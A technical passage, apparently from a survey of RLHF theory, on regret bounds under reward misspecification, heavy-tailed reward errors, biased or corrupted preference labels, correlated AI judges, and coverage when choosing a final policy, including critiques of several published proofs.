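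Their algorithm, MR-KL-UCB (for "misspecification-robust"), takes ζ as an input. It also needs the reference policy, η, a bonus multiplier m and a constant λ. In each round:

1. The learner observes a prompt x.
2. It fits a function R̂ to all past numerical rewards by least squares.
3. For each response y, it computes the bonus b(x, y) = min{1, m·u(x, y) + ζ}. Here u is the largest disagreement between two candidate functions about y, divided by the square root of λ plus their total squared disagreement on past responses.
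4. It adds the bonus to R̂ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.
5. It computes the Gibbs policy of these raised scores.
6. It samples one response from this policy and observes a noisy reward.

Adding ζ restores optimism. If the learner's estimate is within m·u of the best function in the class, and that function is within ζ of the true reward, then the raised score is at least the true reward.

The extra ζ raises every response's score by the same amount, and a Gibbs policy depends only on the differences between scores. The extra ζ therefore affects the policy only where a score or bonus reaches its upper limit.

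### The stated bound

Hong and colleagues assume N candidate functions, rewards between 0 and 1, and noise with tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. They set m to order √log(NT/δ) and λ to at least order d + log(NT/δ) + Tζ², where d is a version of the eluder dimension. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\Big(\eta\big[d\,\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\big]\Big).$$

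A step in the proof, explained below, puts the size of the second term in doubt. The general form still makes sense, because an error that never falls below ζ can add about ηζ² to the regret in every round.

Suppose d·log(NT/δ) is about 200 and ζ = 0.1. The linear term, 0.01·T, equals the logarithmic term after 20,000 rounds. With η = 2 and the constants set to 1, the bound is then 800, or 0.04 per round. After a million rounds it is still about 0.02 per round, and it can't fall below that. With a reward model ten times as accurate (ζ = 0.01), the two terms would become equal only after two million rounds.

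If the class contains only the reward function that swaps A and B, ζ is 0.5. At η = 2, the linear term is of order ηζ² = 0.5 per round, while the Gibbs policy of the swapped scores actually loses 0.210. MR-KL-UCB would do better because of the upper limit on scores. The bonus changes the scores of A, B and C from 0.5, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0.5, which removes B's advantage and reduces the loss to 0.062. The guarantee is much weaker, because the proof's constant of 16 brings the linear term to 8 per round, although the loss can't exceed 1.

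### A missing factor of d

The linear term in the theorem doesn't grow with d. The factor disappears in one lemma of the appendix.

The proof there replaces the ratio u with a width w, the largest disagreement about a response between two candidate functions whose squared differences on past data sum to at most λ. The constant λ is now the size of the confidence set. It has to include Tζ² because a worse function can fit even noise-free data better than the best function in the class, by about that much, so a smaller set might exclude the best function.

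The two definitions imply that w² ≤ 2λu², so the squared widths sum to at most about 2λd. The lemma instead bounds this sum by a constant times d, citing a standard argument. In other papers, the bound from that argument depends on the size of the set. *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs* (2022) bounds the sum by 6·d·log T times the size. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, show that the number of widths above a level ε is at most (4·size/ε² + episode length) times the eluder dimension. The bound in *The Tilted Sampling Problem* is also the product of the set's size and a dimension.

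A case with one response shows that the lemma is false as written. Suppose two candidate functions score the response 0 and 1, and λ = 100. The width stays at 1 until the learner has tried the response more than 100 times, so the squared widths add up to 101. Over 1,000 rounds, d is about 2.4. The ratio of that sum to d grows without limit as λ increases.

With the usual width bound, the rest of the proof gives regret of order

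$$\eta\,d\,\big[\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\big],$$

up to a further logarithm. When ζ = 0, this is still the known logarithmic rate, but the linear term is now d times as large. If the 200 in the example comes from d = 10 and a logarithm of 20, the linear term takes over after 2,000 rounds instead of 20,000. At η = 2, it amounts to 0.2 per round instead of 0.02.

### What classical bandits imply

Earlier work on bandits without a KL penalty suggests that the factor of d has to be there. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study rewards that are linear in d features up to an error of ζ. With k possible responses, they prove a regret bound of order

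$$\sqrt{dT\log(kT)}+\zeta\sqrt d\,T\log T,$$

and show that it is the best possible up to logarithms when k is comparable to T. The learner thus loses about ζ√d per round, which is more than the model's own error.

Ordinary prediction doesn't have this extra factor. Lattimore and colleagues note that if a model is tested on the same kind of responses it was trained on, its average squared error after n observations is of order d/n + ζ². A bandit algorithm, however, chooses its own responses and tends to choose those whose rewards the model overestimates.

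Their lower bound uses a problem with k responses, one of which has a reward g higher than the others. A model with d features can approximate this response's reward to within ζ = g√(8 log k/d). But the features give the learner almost no information about the good response until the learner tries it, so finding it takes about k/2 tries on average, even without noise.

The same construction works with a KL penalty. Let the reference policy be uniform and set η = 2 log k/g. Always giving the good response incurs a penalty of log k/η = g/2, so it is still worth g/2 more than giving the others. A learner that hasn't found it loses about that much per round, and

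$$\frac g2=\frac{\eta\,d\,\zeta^2}{32\log^2 k}.$$

When d is much larger than log² k, this exceeds any fixed multiple of ηζ². k can still be far larger than d, so the search can last long enough for the linear term to dominate the logarithmic one. The theorem's linear term therefore can't be correct in general, but the version with a factor of d is consistent with this example.

The corrected term is η times the square of the classical error, ζ√d. With d = 100, ζ = 0.01 and η = 2, the classical loss is about 0.1 per round and the loss with the penalty is about 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms. The penalty improves the bound only when ηζ√d is below 1. The two losses also measure different things, because only the classical one compares the learner with a policy that always gives the best response.

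### When nobody knows the error

Nobody knows ζ for a real reward model, and the learner can't easily estimate it. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* that estimating ζ seems to require knowing the true average rewards. Guessing it is also risky. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with options that change from round to round, in which LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, fails under misspecification. Their correction needs ζ as an input.

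Hong and colleagues suggest running one copy of MR-KL-UCB for each candidate value of ζ on a grid, such as 1, ½, ¼, …, with an outer algorithm that learns which copy to follow. Eleven copies cover values down to about 0.001. Every copy whose value is at least the true ζ keeps its guarantee. One of these copies overestimates ζ by at most a factor of two, so its linear term is at most four times as large.

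They don't calculate how much regret the selection among copies adds. Foster and colleagues calculate it for bandits without a KL penalty. They combine several copies of a base algorithm and, for linear rewards, get regret of order d√T·log T + ζ√d·T without knowing ζ. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) also gets a linear term of ζ√d·T without knowing ζ, for losses that can change every round. Both bounds already contain a √T term that can include the regret from selection. Under a KL penalty, regret of order √T from selection would exceed the logarithmic term and could be the largest part of the total when ζ is small.

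Foster and colleagues also use a less strict measure of error. They take the largest squared error for each prompt and average it over the prompts that occur, so a large error on a rare prompt has little effect.

### Several steps

For tasks with H steps and random outcomes, Hong and colleagues propose MR-KL-LSVI. Before each episode, the learner computes a policy for each step, working backwards from the last. At each step, it labels past data with the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and fits a function to these labels. It then adds a bonus that includes ζ to the fitted function, computes a Gibbs policy from the result, and passes the resulting value back to the previous step.

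The stated regret, up to logarithms, is of order

$$\eta\big[H^2 d_{\rm RL}+H^3T\zeta^2\big],$$

where T counts episodes and d_RL adds up the complexity of all H steps. An error at one step affects the value estimates at all earlier steps. Squaring the accumulated errors and adding them up produces a factor of H², and each episode has H steps at which the model can be wrong by ζ.

The main theorem assumes that the estimates are optimistic, with errors of at most twice the bonus, that the squared bonuses have a bounded sum, and that the observed sums of squared bonuses and of regret stay close to their expected values. Hong and colleagues argue that MR-KL-LSVI meets these conditions if the function classes are finite and, in every episode, some candidate function comes within ζ of the target at each step. This target includes the learner's estimate for the next step, so the class must approximate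 the learner's intermediate estimates as well as the true rewards.

The proof that the sum of squared bonuses is bounded relies on the same faulty width bound. With the usual width bound, the linear term in the regret bound also includes ηH²·d_RL·Tζ². Even the stated regret bound is weak. With H = 10, η = 2 and ζ = 0.1, its linear term is 20 per episode, though an episode's total reward is at most 10. For the term to be 1, ζ must be about 0.022.

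### When reward errors have heavy tails

These theorems use numerical rewards, and Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work. They also require a limit on the error that holds for every possible response, including nonsensical ones that no labeller has seen. If errors can be arbitrarily large, ζ is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error. A distribution of scores has a heavy tail if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the scores of the reference policy's responses have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

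Suppose the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³. The probability of a score above one million is then 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, increases the average score by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.0003, because the change affects one response in 100,000. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

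The policy's true quality hardly changes, since it almost always behaves like the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. A stronger penalty doesn't rule it out. With heavy-tailed scores, the normalising constant Z in the Gibbs formula is infinite at every β, so the Gibbs policy doesn't exist and the penalised score has no maximum.

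The result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Limiting the reward model's scores to a fixed range prevents the problem, and much of the theory in this area assumes such a range. But a limit can also introduce errors. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with a capped reward would ignore very large gains and losses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These models therefore seem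 safe from this failure, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and if quality has no upper limit. Light tails are not enough without independence, which is doubtful in practice. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution and only responses within one standard deviation of the mean have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large errors, so stronger selection for the score can't raise average quality more than one standard deviation above the original mean. They suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimisation that other researchers have measured.

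### When preferences don't follow from rewards

A learner can also have the wrong model of how people choose. If preferences run in cycles or depend on context, no reward function reproduces them under the Bradley-Terry model. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep a simple reward model in such cases and try to reduce the noise in its fit.

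Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences. It then fits the simple model by minimising

$$\text{loss on labelled pairs}\;-\;\text{predicted loss on those pairs}\;+\;\text{predicted loss on fresh pairs}.$$

The fresh pairs come from the reference policy, and the auxiliary model predicts their labels, so they need no human labels. If the labelled pairs also came from the reference policy, the last two terms cancel on average, so the fit has the same target as before.

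The length model shows why this helps. Comparisons of A with B push its fit towards shorter answers, and comparisons of A with C push it towards longer ones, so in a small dataset the result depends heavily on which pairs happen to occur. The correction replaces the effect of those particular pairs with an average over many pairs. If the simple model were correct, its best version would fit every kind of pair without systematic error, leaving nothing to correct. Ye and colleagues prove that the correction reduces variance when the model is misspecified and, for large samples, leaves it unchanged when the model is correct.

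They also split the expected loss in reward into a part caused by misspecification and a part caused by sampling noise. VRPO reduces only the part caused by noise. The misspecification part is the same for VRPO and the method it improves on, so with unlimited data both converge to the same imperfect policy.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a GPT model chose VRPO's answers over those of ordinary DPO 78–81% of the time. Against the strongest competitor, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, VRPO won 53–64% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates against the starting model were 93.0% for VRPO, 92.2% for that competitor and 83.9% for DPO. The gains were smaller on a summarisation task, where the available reference policy differed from the one that had produced the labelled summaries.

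In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) target preferences directly rather than through a reward. With enough data, their method finds the right target if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. This protects against a wrong preference model when developers know exactly which policy produced the responses. Online RLHF meets that condition because the learner generates the responses. However, the analysis of VRPO covers only a fixed dataset and gives no bound on cumulative regret.

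## When the preference labels are biased

A reward model that can represent the true reward still learns the wrong one if its labels are biased. Labellers can err at random or in a consistent direction, and only the random errors average out.

In the example with three responses, people prefer A to B 62% of the time. If labellers misclick at random on 20% of comparisons, the rate falls to 57%. The learner then needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect the difference, and the fitted reward difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, but A still comes first. If labellers instead consistently judge B as if its reward were 1 point higher, they prefer A only 38% of the time, so B comes first.

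### A budget for bias

Shi and colleagues study a learner that gets labels from M sources over K rounds, which they call episodes. The sources can be people, AI judges or simple rules. In each round, the learner's policy and a fixed reference policy each produce a response, and every source says which of the two it prefers. Let p\*ₖ be the probability that an ideal source would prefer the learner's response in round k, and pₖᵐ the probability that source m does. The bias budget ω limits each source's total deviation:

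$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m-p_k^*\big|\le\omega\qquad\text{for every source } m.$$

The limit on the bias must hold whichever comparisons the learner makes. The bias can change over time and depend on what has happened so far, as long as it stays within the limit. The sources' labels must be independent of each other given the two responses.

Regret is defined differently here because a policy's value is the ideal probability that its response beats the reference policy's, with no KL penalty. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, always answering A wins 61.8% of the time, always answering B 50%, and always answering C 38.2%. The best policy always answers A, so a learner that always answers B has a regret of 0.118 per round.

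### The four steps of RL-MSIP

The algorithm is called RL-MSIP, for "RL from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences". It covers tasks with H steps and random outcomes as well as single responses. In each round:

1. The learner fits a reward function to past labels by weighted least squares. A comparison gets a lower weight if the learner was very uncertain about it when it was made.
2. It estimates how the environment responds to its actions, again with weights. It concentrates on errors that would change the predicted value of a plan.
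3. It estimates each policy's chance of beating the reference policy, adds bonuses for uncertainty about preferences and about the environment, and uses the policy with the highest total.
4. It keeps a random selection of past data for the next fit. Influential data are more likely to stay, and the learner counts each kept item several times if its chance of staying was low.

The second step is unnecessary for a single response from a language model.

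### The upper and lower bounds

The short form of the result is that regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega.$$

With a million rounds, four sources and a budget of 100, this is 500 + 100 = 600. Adding sources reduces only the first term. With 100 sources, both terms are 100, and adding more helps little.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of √(K/M) and ω. The √(K/M) part holds even for unbiased labels, because one option can be better than the others by a margin too small to detect from KM labels. For the ω part, they consider two options whose ideal chances of beating the reference are ½ + ω/K and ½. Every source labels by tossing a coin, which uses at most ω of the budget and leaves the learner unable to tell which option is better. The learner chooses the worse option half the time on average, so its regret is about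 ω/2.

The upper bound matches this only in its dependence on K, M and ω, and only when the learner knows how the environment responds. The full bound for linear models has more factors. In the table, d is the number of features in the reward model and p is the number in the model of the environment. The last column sets d, p and H to 10 and keeps the million rounds, four sources and budget of 100.

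| Part of the bound | Known environment | Unknown environment | Size, known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | d√(K/M) | d√(K/M) | 5,000 / 5,000 |
| Label bias | dω | (d + Hp)ω | 1,000 / 11,000 |
| Learning the environment | none | √(H²p³K) | 0 / 316,000 |

Adding sources doesn't reduce the last term, because all M labels describe the same pair of outcomes. For an agent in an unfamiliar environment, this term can make the benefit of more labels negligible.

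For general function classes, eluder dimensions and the logarithms of class sizes replace the feature counts. The filtering in the fourth step also adds HKε, where ε is the filter's accuracy. This term is at most √K only if ε is at most 1/(H√K). But the chance of keeping an item is proportional to 1/ε², so at that accuracy the filter keeps nearly everything.

### What happens when the learner ignores bias

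According to Shi and colleagues, an optimistic learner that treats all labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. In the case with a budget of 100, that means a regret of 100,000 instead of 600. Their proof takes this rate from earlier work on bandits with corrupted rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a simple example of such a failure, where corrupting a few early observations of the best option can make the learner drop it permanently.

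Suppose the learner estimates the win rates of A, B and C separately, and after n tries adds a bonus of √(log K/(Mn)), which is large enough to cover random noise. All four sources understate A's win rate by 0.3 at first, so A appears to win 31.8% of the time. After about 104 tries, A's estimate plus the bonus falls below B's 50%. The learner then stops trying A and never receives the unbiased labels that would follow. The bias has used only 31 of the budget of 100, but regret over a million rounds is about 118,000.

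Over 100 million rounds, about 139 biased tries would be enough to cause regret of about 11.8 million. Regret thus grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the bias needed to cause it grows only logarithmically, which is even worse than ω√K.

An optimistic learner can still stop choosing A if biased labels understate its win rate, because the confidence interval then excludes the true win rate. Misleading the learner by overstating B would take much more bias, because the learner would keep choosing B and its unbiased labels would correct the estimate. When responses share features, a biased label for one also changes the estimates for all similar ones.

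### How weighting limits the damage

When the options are separate, the learner can easily allow for the bias by adding 100/n to each bonus, since a total bias of 100 can change an average over n tries by at most 100/n. The raised estimate for A then never falls below its true win rate. The learner drops B after about 1,450 tries and C after about 620, and its total regret is about 320.

When options share features, the learner can't assign the bias to one option. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies numerical rewards with total corruption C and explains why the obvious extension leads to too much regret. An observation with features z has an uncertainty factor u = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). Each corrupted observation can shift the estimate in proportion to u, which can be as large as a constant, so the confidence radius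 must grow from about √d to √d + C. The bonus is the radius times u, and the u's add up to about √(dK), so regret is of order d√K + C√(dK).

In the three-response example, u is about 1/√n, so the extra bonus is 100/√n instead of 100/n. The learner could then try B almost 750,000 times before dropping it.

He and colleagues instead give each observation the weight

$$w=\min\{1,\ a/u\},$$

where a is a threshold. An observation's influence is now at most a, however uncertain the learner was, so corruption adds only aC to the radius. Setting a = √d/C keeps the radius at about √d. Rounds with full weight then contribute about d√K to regret. In the other rounds u equals wu²/a, and the wu² add up to about d, so these rounds contribute about √d × d/a = dC. The total is of order d√K + dC.

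RL-MSIP uses the same idea, but its published proof has a gap because the algorithm multiplies the preference bonus by at most ½, which can make the bonus too small to cover the uncertainty. With full bonuses, the stated confidence radius would give a bias term of order d√(ωK), or 10,000d in the example. For linear preference probabilities in a known environment, He and colleagues' theorem closes the gap. Its first term is proportional to the noise in each observation, and averaging M independent labels divides that noise by √M. This gives d√(K/M) + dω, as Shi and colleagues state.

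### Flipped labels and rare bad outcomes

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) had already applied these weights to preference labels. In its model, an adversary sees the chosen pair and the true label and can flip up to C labels in total. Regret counts the reward lost by both responses and is of order κd√T + κdC, where κ is again one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve. If rewards can differ by up to 3, κ is about 22. A second version of the algorithm removes κ from the first term but not from the second, so biased labels can still add a lot of regret when reward gaps are wide. In simulations with several kinds of attack, the weighted method had lower regret than existing dueling-bandit algorithms.

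Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure regret in the average result of the worst outcomes, a share α of the total. Flipped labels do more harm under this objective, because they may concern exactly those outcomes. For a known environment, the bound is of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt{K/\alpha}+\kappa dC/\alpha.$$

For the worst 10% of outcomes, the noise term is about 3.2 times as large as for the ordinary average, and the term for flipped labels is 10 times as large. The weighted method had lower regret than an unweighted robust version under all four simulated attacks.

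### When the budget is unknown

All these algorithms need an upper limit on the bias. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M), which is 500 in the example. The bound keeps the same order as for unbiased labels if the true ω is no larger than this limit, but otherwise the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the trivial limit of K.

He et al. prove that a learner can tolerate more bias only by accepting more regret when the labels are unbiased. If an algorithm's regret without corruption is at most R, then corruption of order R/d can make its regret linear. To keep regret low, the learner must rarely try options that look poor, so an adversary needs to corrupt only those few tries.

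### Labels from a fixed AI judge

The budget fits temporary problems, such as a faulty batch of labels, much better than it fits a judge with stable opinions. The limit must hold even if the learner asks about the same pair in every round, so such a judge meets a budget of 100 over a million rounds only if its preference probability is within 0.0001 of the ideal on every pair.

If the average bias is a constant b per round, then ω = bK and the lower bound is also proportional to K, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for all biases of that size. A misspecified reward class has the same effect. With b = 0.01 and four sources, the bias term overtakes the noise term after 2,500 rounds.

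A robust algorithm keeps the average loss to at most order db, so regret can be linear without being large. Some bias is also harmless. The random misclicks change the A–B preference probability by 0.049, which also makes ω grow linearly, but they don't change the best response. A deterministic judge that always picks A over B ranks the two correctly, although its probability of picking A is 0.38 above the ideal 0.62.

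A learner trained on one AI judge can have low regret by that judge's standard even if the judge is biased. Experiments that use the same reward model for training labels and evaluation, as Chen and colleagues' main test did, measure only regret by that standard. Detecting the judge's bias requires at least some labels from people.

### When more judges help

Adding judges reduces random noise if their errors are independent. It can also reduce bias if the judges err in different directions, but not a bias they all share. Shi and colleagues' proof uses only the average deviation of all the sources, so a judge that favours long answers can offset one that favours short ones.

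AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about whether one text follows from another. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Nine judges with this correlation are worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The panel agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent votes. On the two other datasets of this kind, the best judge beat the panel. A test with pairwise preferences also gave about two effective votes.

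The judges in the main test ran at temperature zero, so asking them again would produce essentially the same errors. In Shi and colleagues' model, such errors count as bias, not noise. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of reliable labels needed.

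Better aggregation can help when only a minority of judges fail. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to those scores. A few extreme scores can move an average arbitrarily far, but the geometric median stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the judges fail. In tests with 13 open-weight judges, the geometric median was about 19% better than averaging when the researchers corrupted scores across several attributes. The average is better when the errors are purely random and Gaussian.

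This doesn't carry over directly to single preference labels. Suppose two judges each independently prefer A to B 62% of the time, and a third always prefers B. Averaged over many comparisons, A gets 41% of the votes, which puts B first. A majority vote on each comparison gives A an even lower share, because A wins only when both unbiased judges choose it, which happens 38% of the time. Estimating each judge's win rate separately and taking the median gives the correct 62%. The learner therefore needs to know which judge gave each label and to have enough labels from each judge.

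### Corrupted datasets and online learning

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) studies corrupted labels in a fixed dataset. It adds an unknown shift to the reward difference in each comparison and assumes that most shifts are zero. This assumption suits occasional mistakes or attacks, but not a judge that favours flattery in every comparison.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an attacker change a share f of the comparisons, including the responses themselves. The learner fits a reward model to the share 1 − f of the data that the model explains best, and then chooses a policy pessimistically. If the data cover all directions well, the gap that remains however much data is collected is of order f·exp(√log(1/f)). Under two weaker coverage conditions, it is of order √f or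 f^(1/4). With 1% of the data corrupted and all other factors set to 1, the three gaps are 0.09, 0.10 and 0.32.

If the same share f of an online learner's labels is flipped, then C = fK, and Di and colleagues' bound gives an average regret of order κdf once K is large. The bound doesn't require a coverage assumption, because the learner collects the comparisons it needs. But the timing of the bias also matters online. In a fixed dataset, 104 biased comparisons involving A have the same effect wherever they appear, and unbiased ones can outweigh them. If the biased comparisons come first in online learning, a learner that doesn't account for bias may never collect the unbiased ones.

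## Coverage, and choosing the policy to return after a fixed number of rounds

Regret counts every policy used during a run, but a developer with a fixed number of labels usually wants one good model at the end. How good that model can be depends above all on whether the comparisons collected during the run include the responses the best policy would give.

### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient measures how well one policy's responses represent another's. For data from a policy π and the best policy π\*, it is

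$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient is 1 if π and the best policy are identical and larger otherwise. If the best policy nearly always gives one response and π gives it once in 100 tries, the coefficient is about 100.

It limits how much reward errors can grow between the data and the best policy. If e(y) is the error in the estimated reward of response y, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

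$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[|e|\big]\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi)\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[e^2\big]}.$$

A coefficient of 2 therefore raises the error by a factor of at most 1.41, and twice as many comparisons make up for that.

These are the coefficients for four policies in the three-response example, with β = 0.5:

| Policy | Value gap | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0 | 1 |
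| Reference policy | 0.154 | 1.53 |
| Always A | 0.204 | infinite |
| Gibbs policy of the swapped rewards | 0.210 | 1.99 |

The swapped policy has the largest value gap, but it still gives A about a quarter of the time, so its responses are informative about the best policy. The policy that always gives A has a slightly smaller gap, but its data contain no information about B and C.

### Why a small value gap implies good coverage

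Apart from policies like "always A", a better value does guarantee better coverage. Huang and colleagues prove this for every policy whose probabilities stay within a factor of e^(R/β) of the reference policy's:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi)\ \le\ 1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa(u)=\frac{(u-1)^2}{u-1-\log u}.$$

The function κ(u) is close to 2 when u is close to 1, and close to u when u is large. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy always meets the condition on the policies. The learner can therefore start by discarding every policy that fails the condition, and it loses nothing by doing so.

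The published proof combines two known inequalities between divergences. A shorter argument gives the same result. Let ρ(y) be the ratio π\*(y)/π(y), leaving out the prompt. Its average over π's responses is 1. Together with the identity that the value gap equals β KL(π, π\*), this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi)-1=\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[(\rho-1)^2\big],\qquad \frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta}=\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\rho-1-\log\rho\big].$$

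For each response, the first bracket divided by the second is κ(ρ), which increases with ρ. Both policies are within a factor of e^(R/β) of the reference policy, so ρ is at most e^(2R/β). The first bracket is therefore at most κ(e^(2R/β)) times the second, and averaging over π gives the lemma.

Without the penalty, no such result holds. Huang and colleagues give the example of a bandit in which one option has a reward of R and the others R − 2ε. With R = 1 and ε = 0.001, a learner that always picks a second-best option loses only 0.002 per round, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because it never tries the best option.

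The penalty changes which policies count as good. With two options, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the best policy picks the first option 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%. Always picking the second now has a value gap of 0.348, mostly because of the penalty. Only policies that try both options can come close to the best value.

### How loose the lemma becomes as β falls

For the swapped policy at β = 0.5, the lemma gives 1 + 57.9 × 0.4205 ≈ 25.4, compared with the true coefficient of 1.99. The difference depends strongly on β:

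| β | Value gap of the swapped policy | True coverage coefficient | Lemma's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 1.007 | 1.009 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.21 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 1.99 | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.493 | 147 | 2.4 billion |

The bound is loose mostly because of the ratio it assumes between the two policies. The lemma allows a ratio of up to e^(2R/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.5, whereas the largest ratio in the example is e ≈ 2.7. Using 2.7 in κ gives a bound of 2.73.

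The lemma's bound can't be much tighter in general, though. Suppose the reference policy gives A once in 22,000 responses and β is 0.1. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for everything else, while the reward model assigns 0 to A and 1 to everything else. The best policy then gives A half the time, and the Gibbs policy of the reward model gives it about once in 485 million responses. The value gap is only 0.069, but the coverage coefficient is 121 million. The lemma's bound is 340 million, which is less than three times the coverage coefficient.

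When the penalty is weak, a small value gap is therefore not evidence of good coverage. The lemma guarantees a coefficient of at most 2 only if the value gap is below 0.0086 at β = 0.5, or below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues treat β as a moderate constant, and their later results are useful only if that holds.

They also prove a second bound, which uses the reward errors themselves:

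$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi_r)\ \le\ \min_b\ \Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[e^{|r^*(y)-r(y)-b|/\beta}\big]\Big)^2,$$

where r\* is the true reward, π_r is the Gibbs policy of the estimate r, and b is any constant. For the swapped rewards it gives 5.5 at β = 0.5 and 586 at β = 0.1. This is far better than the lemma, but a learner can't compute it without knowing the errors, whereas regret theorems limit the value gap directly.

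### Keeping a random or averaged policy

The simplest way to turn a regret bound into a final model is to pick one of the T past policies uniformly at random. That policy's expected value gap is exactly Reg(T)/T. The method needs no extra labels and almost no storage, because the developer can draw the round number before the run starts and save only that round's policy.

The drawback is that the random draw can return a bad policy. Suppose the learner uses the swapped reward model for 100 rounds and the correct one for the next 900. The expected gap is 0.021, but the learner has a 10% chance of returning the swapped policy, whose gap is 0.210. Drawing only from the second half of the run avoids the earliest policies and at most doubles the proved bound.

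An averaged policy picks a past policy at random for each new response, instead of picking one and using it for every response. Its expected reward is the average of the past policies' rewards, and its KL penalty is at most the average of theirs because KL divergence is convex. Its gap is therefore also at most Reg(T)/T. In the example with 100 bad rounds, the averaged policy's gap is 0.0024, about a ninth of the average gap. It gives A 62% of the time, close to the ideal 67%, and small departures from the best policy reduce the KL-penalized reward very little.

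The developer has to store every past policy and keep them all available when the model is in use. This is feasible if the run uses a few large batches, but not if it updates after every comparison. Averaging the networks' weights would save the storage, but it produces a different policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The guarantees for both methods depend on every factor in the regret bound, including the eluder dimension or coverability coefficient. If misspecification or biased labels make regret grow linearly with the number of rounds, the bound on the returned policy's suboptimality never falls below a fixed positive level.

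### Choosing the best past policy on validation comparisons

The best past policy is at least as good as the average one, so its gap is also at most Reg(T)/T and may be much smaller. XPO returns this policy in its final step, and Xie and colleagues note that the learner can identify it with validation data. Xiong and colleagues' batched method needs the same step.

Validation requires new labels. Suppose two policies have similar rewards and equal KL penalties, and their values differ by Δ. The slope of the logistic curve at zero is ¼, so the better policy wins about ½ + Δ/4 of direct comparisons. After n comparisons, the observed win rate has a standard error of 1/(2√n). The difference amounts to two standard errors when

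$$n=\frac{16}{\Delta^2}.$$

That is 1,600 comparisons for Δ = 0.1 and 160,000 for Δ = 0.01. In the three-response example, the best policy beats the swapped one 55.1% of the time, so it takes about 385 comparisons to tell them apart. Wide reward differences require more comparisons.

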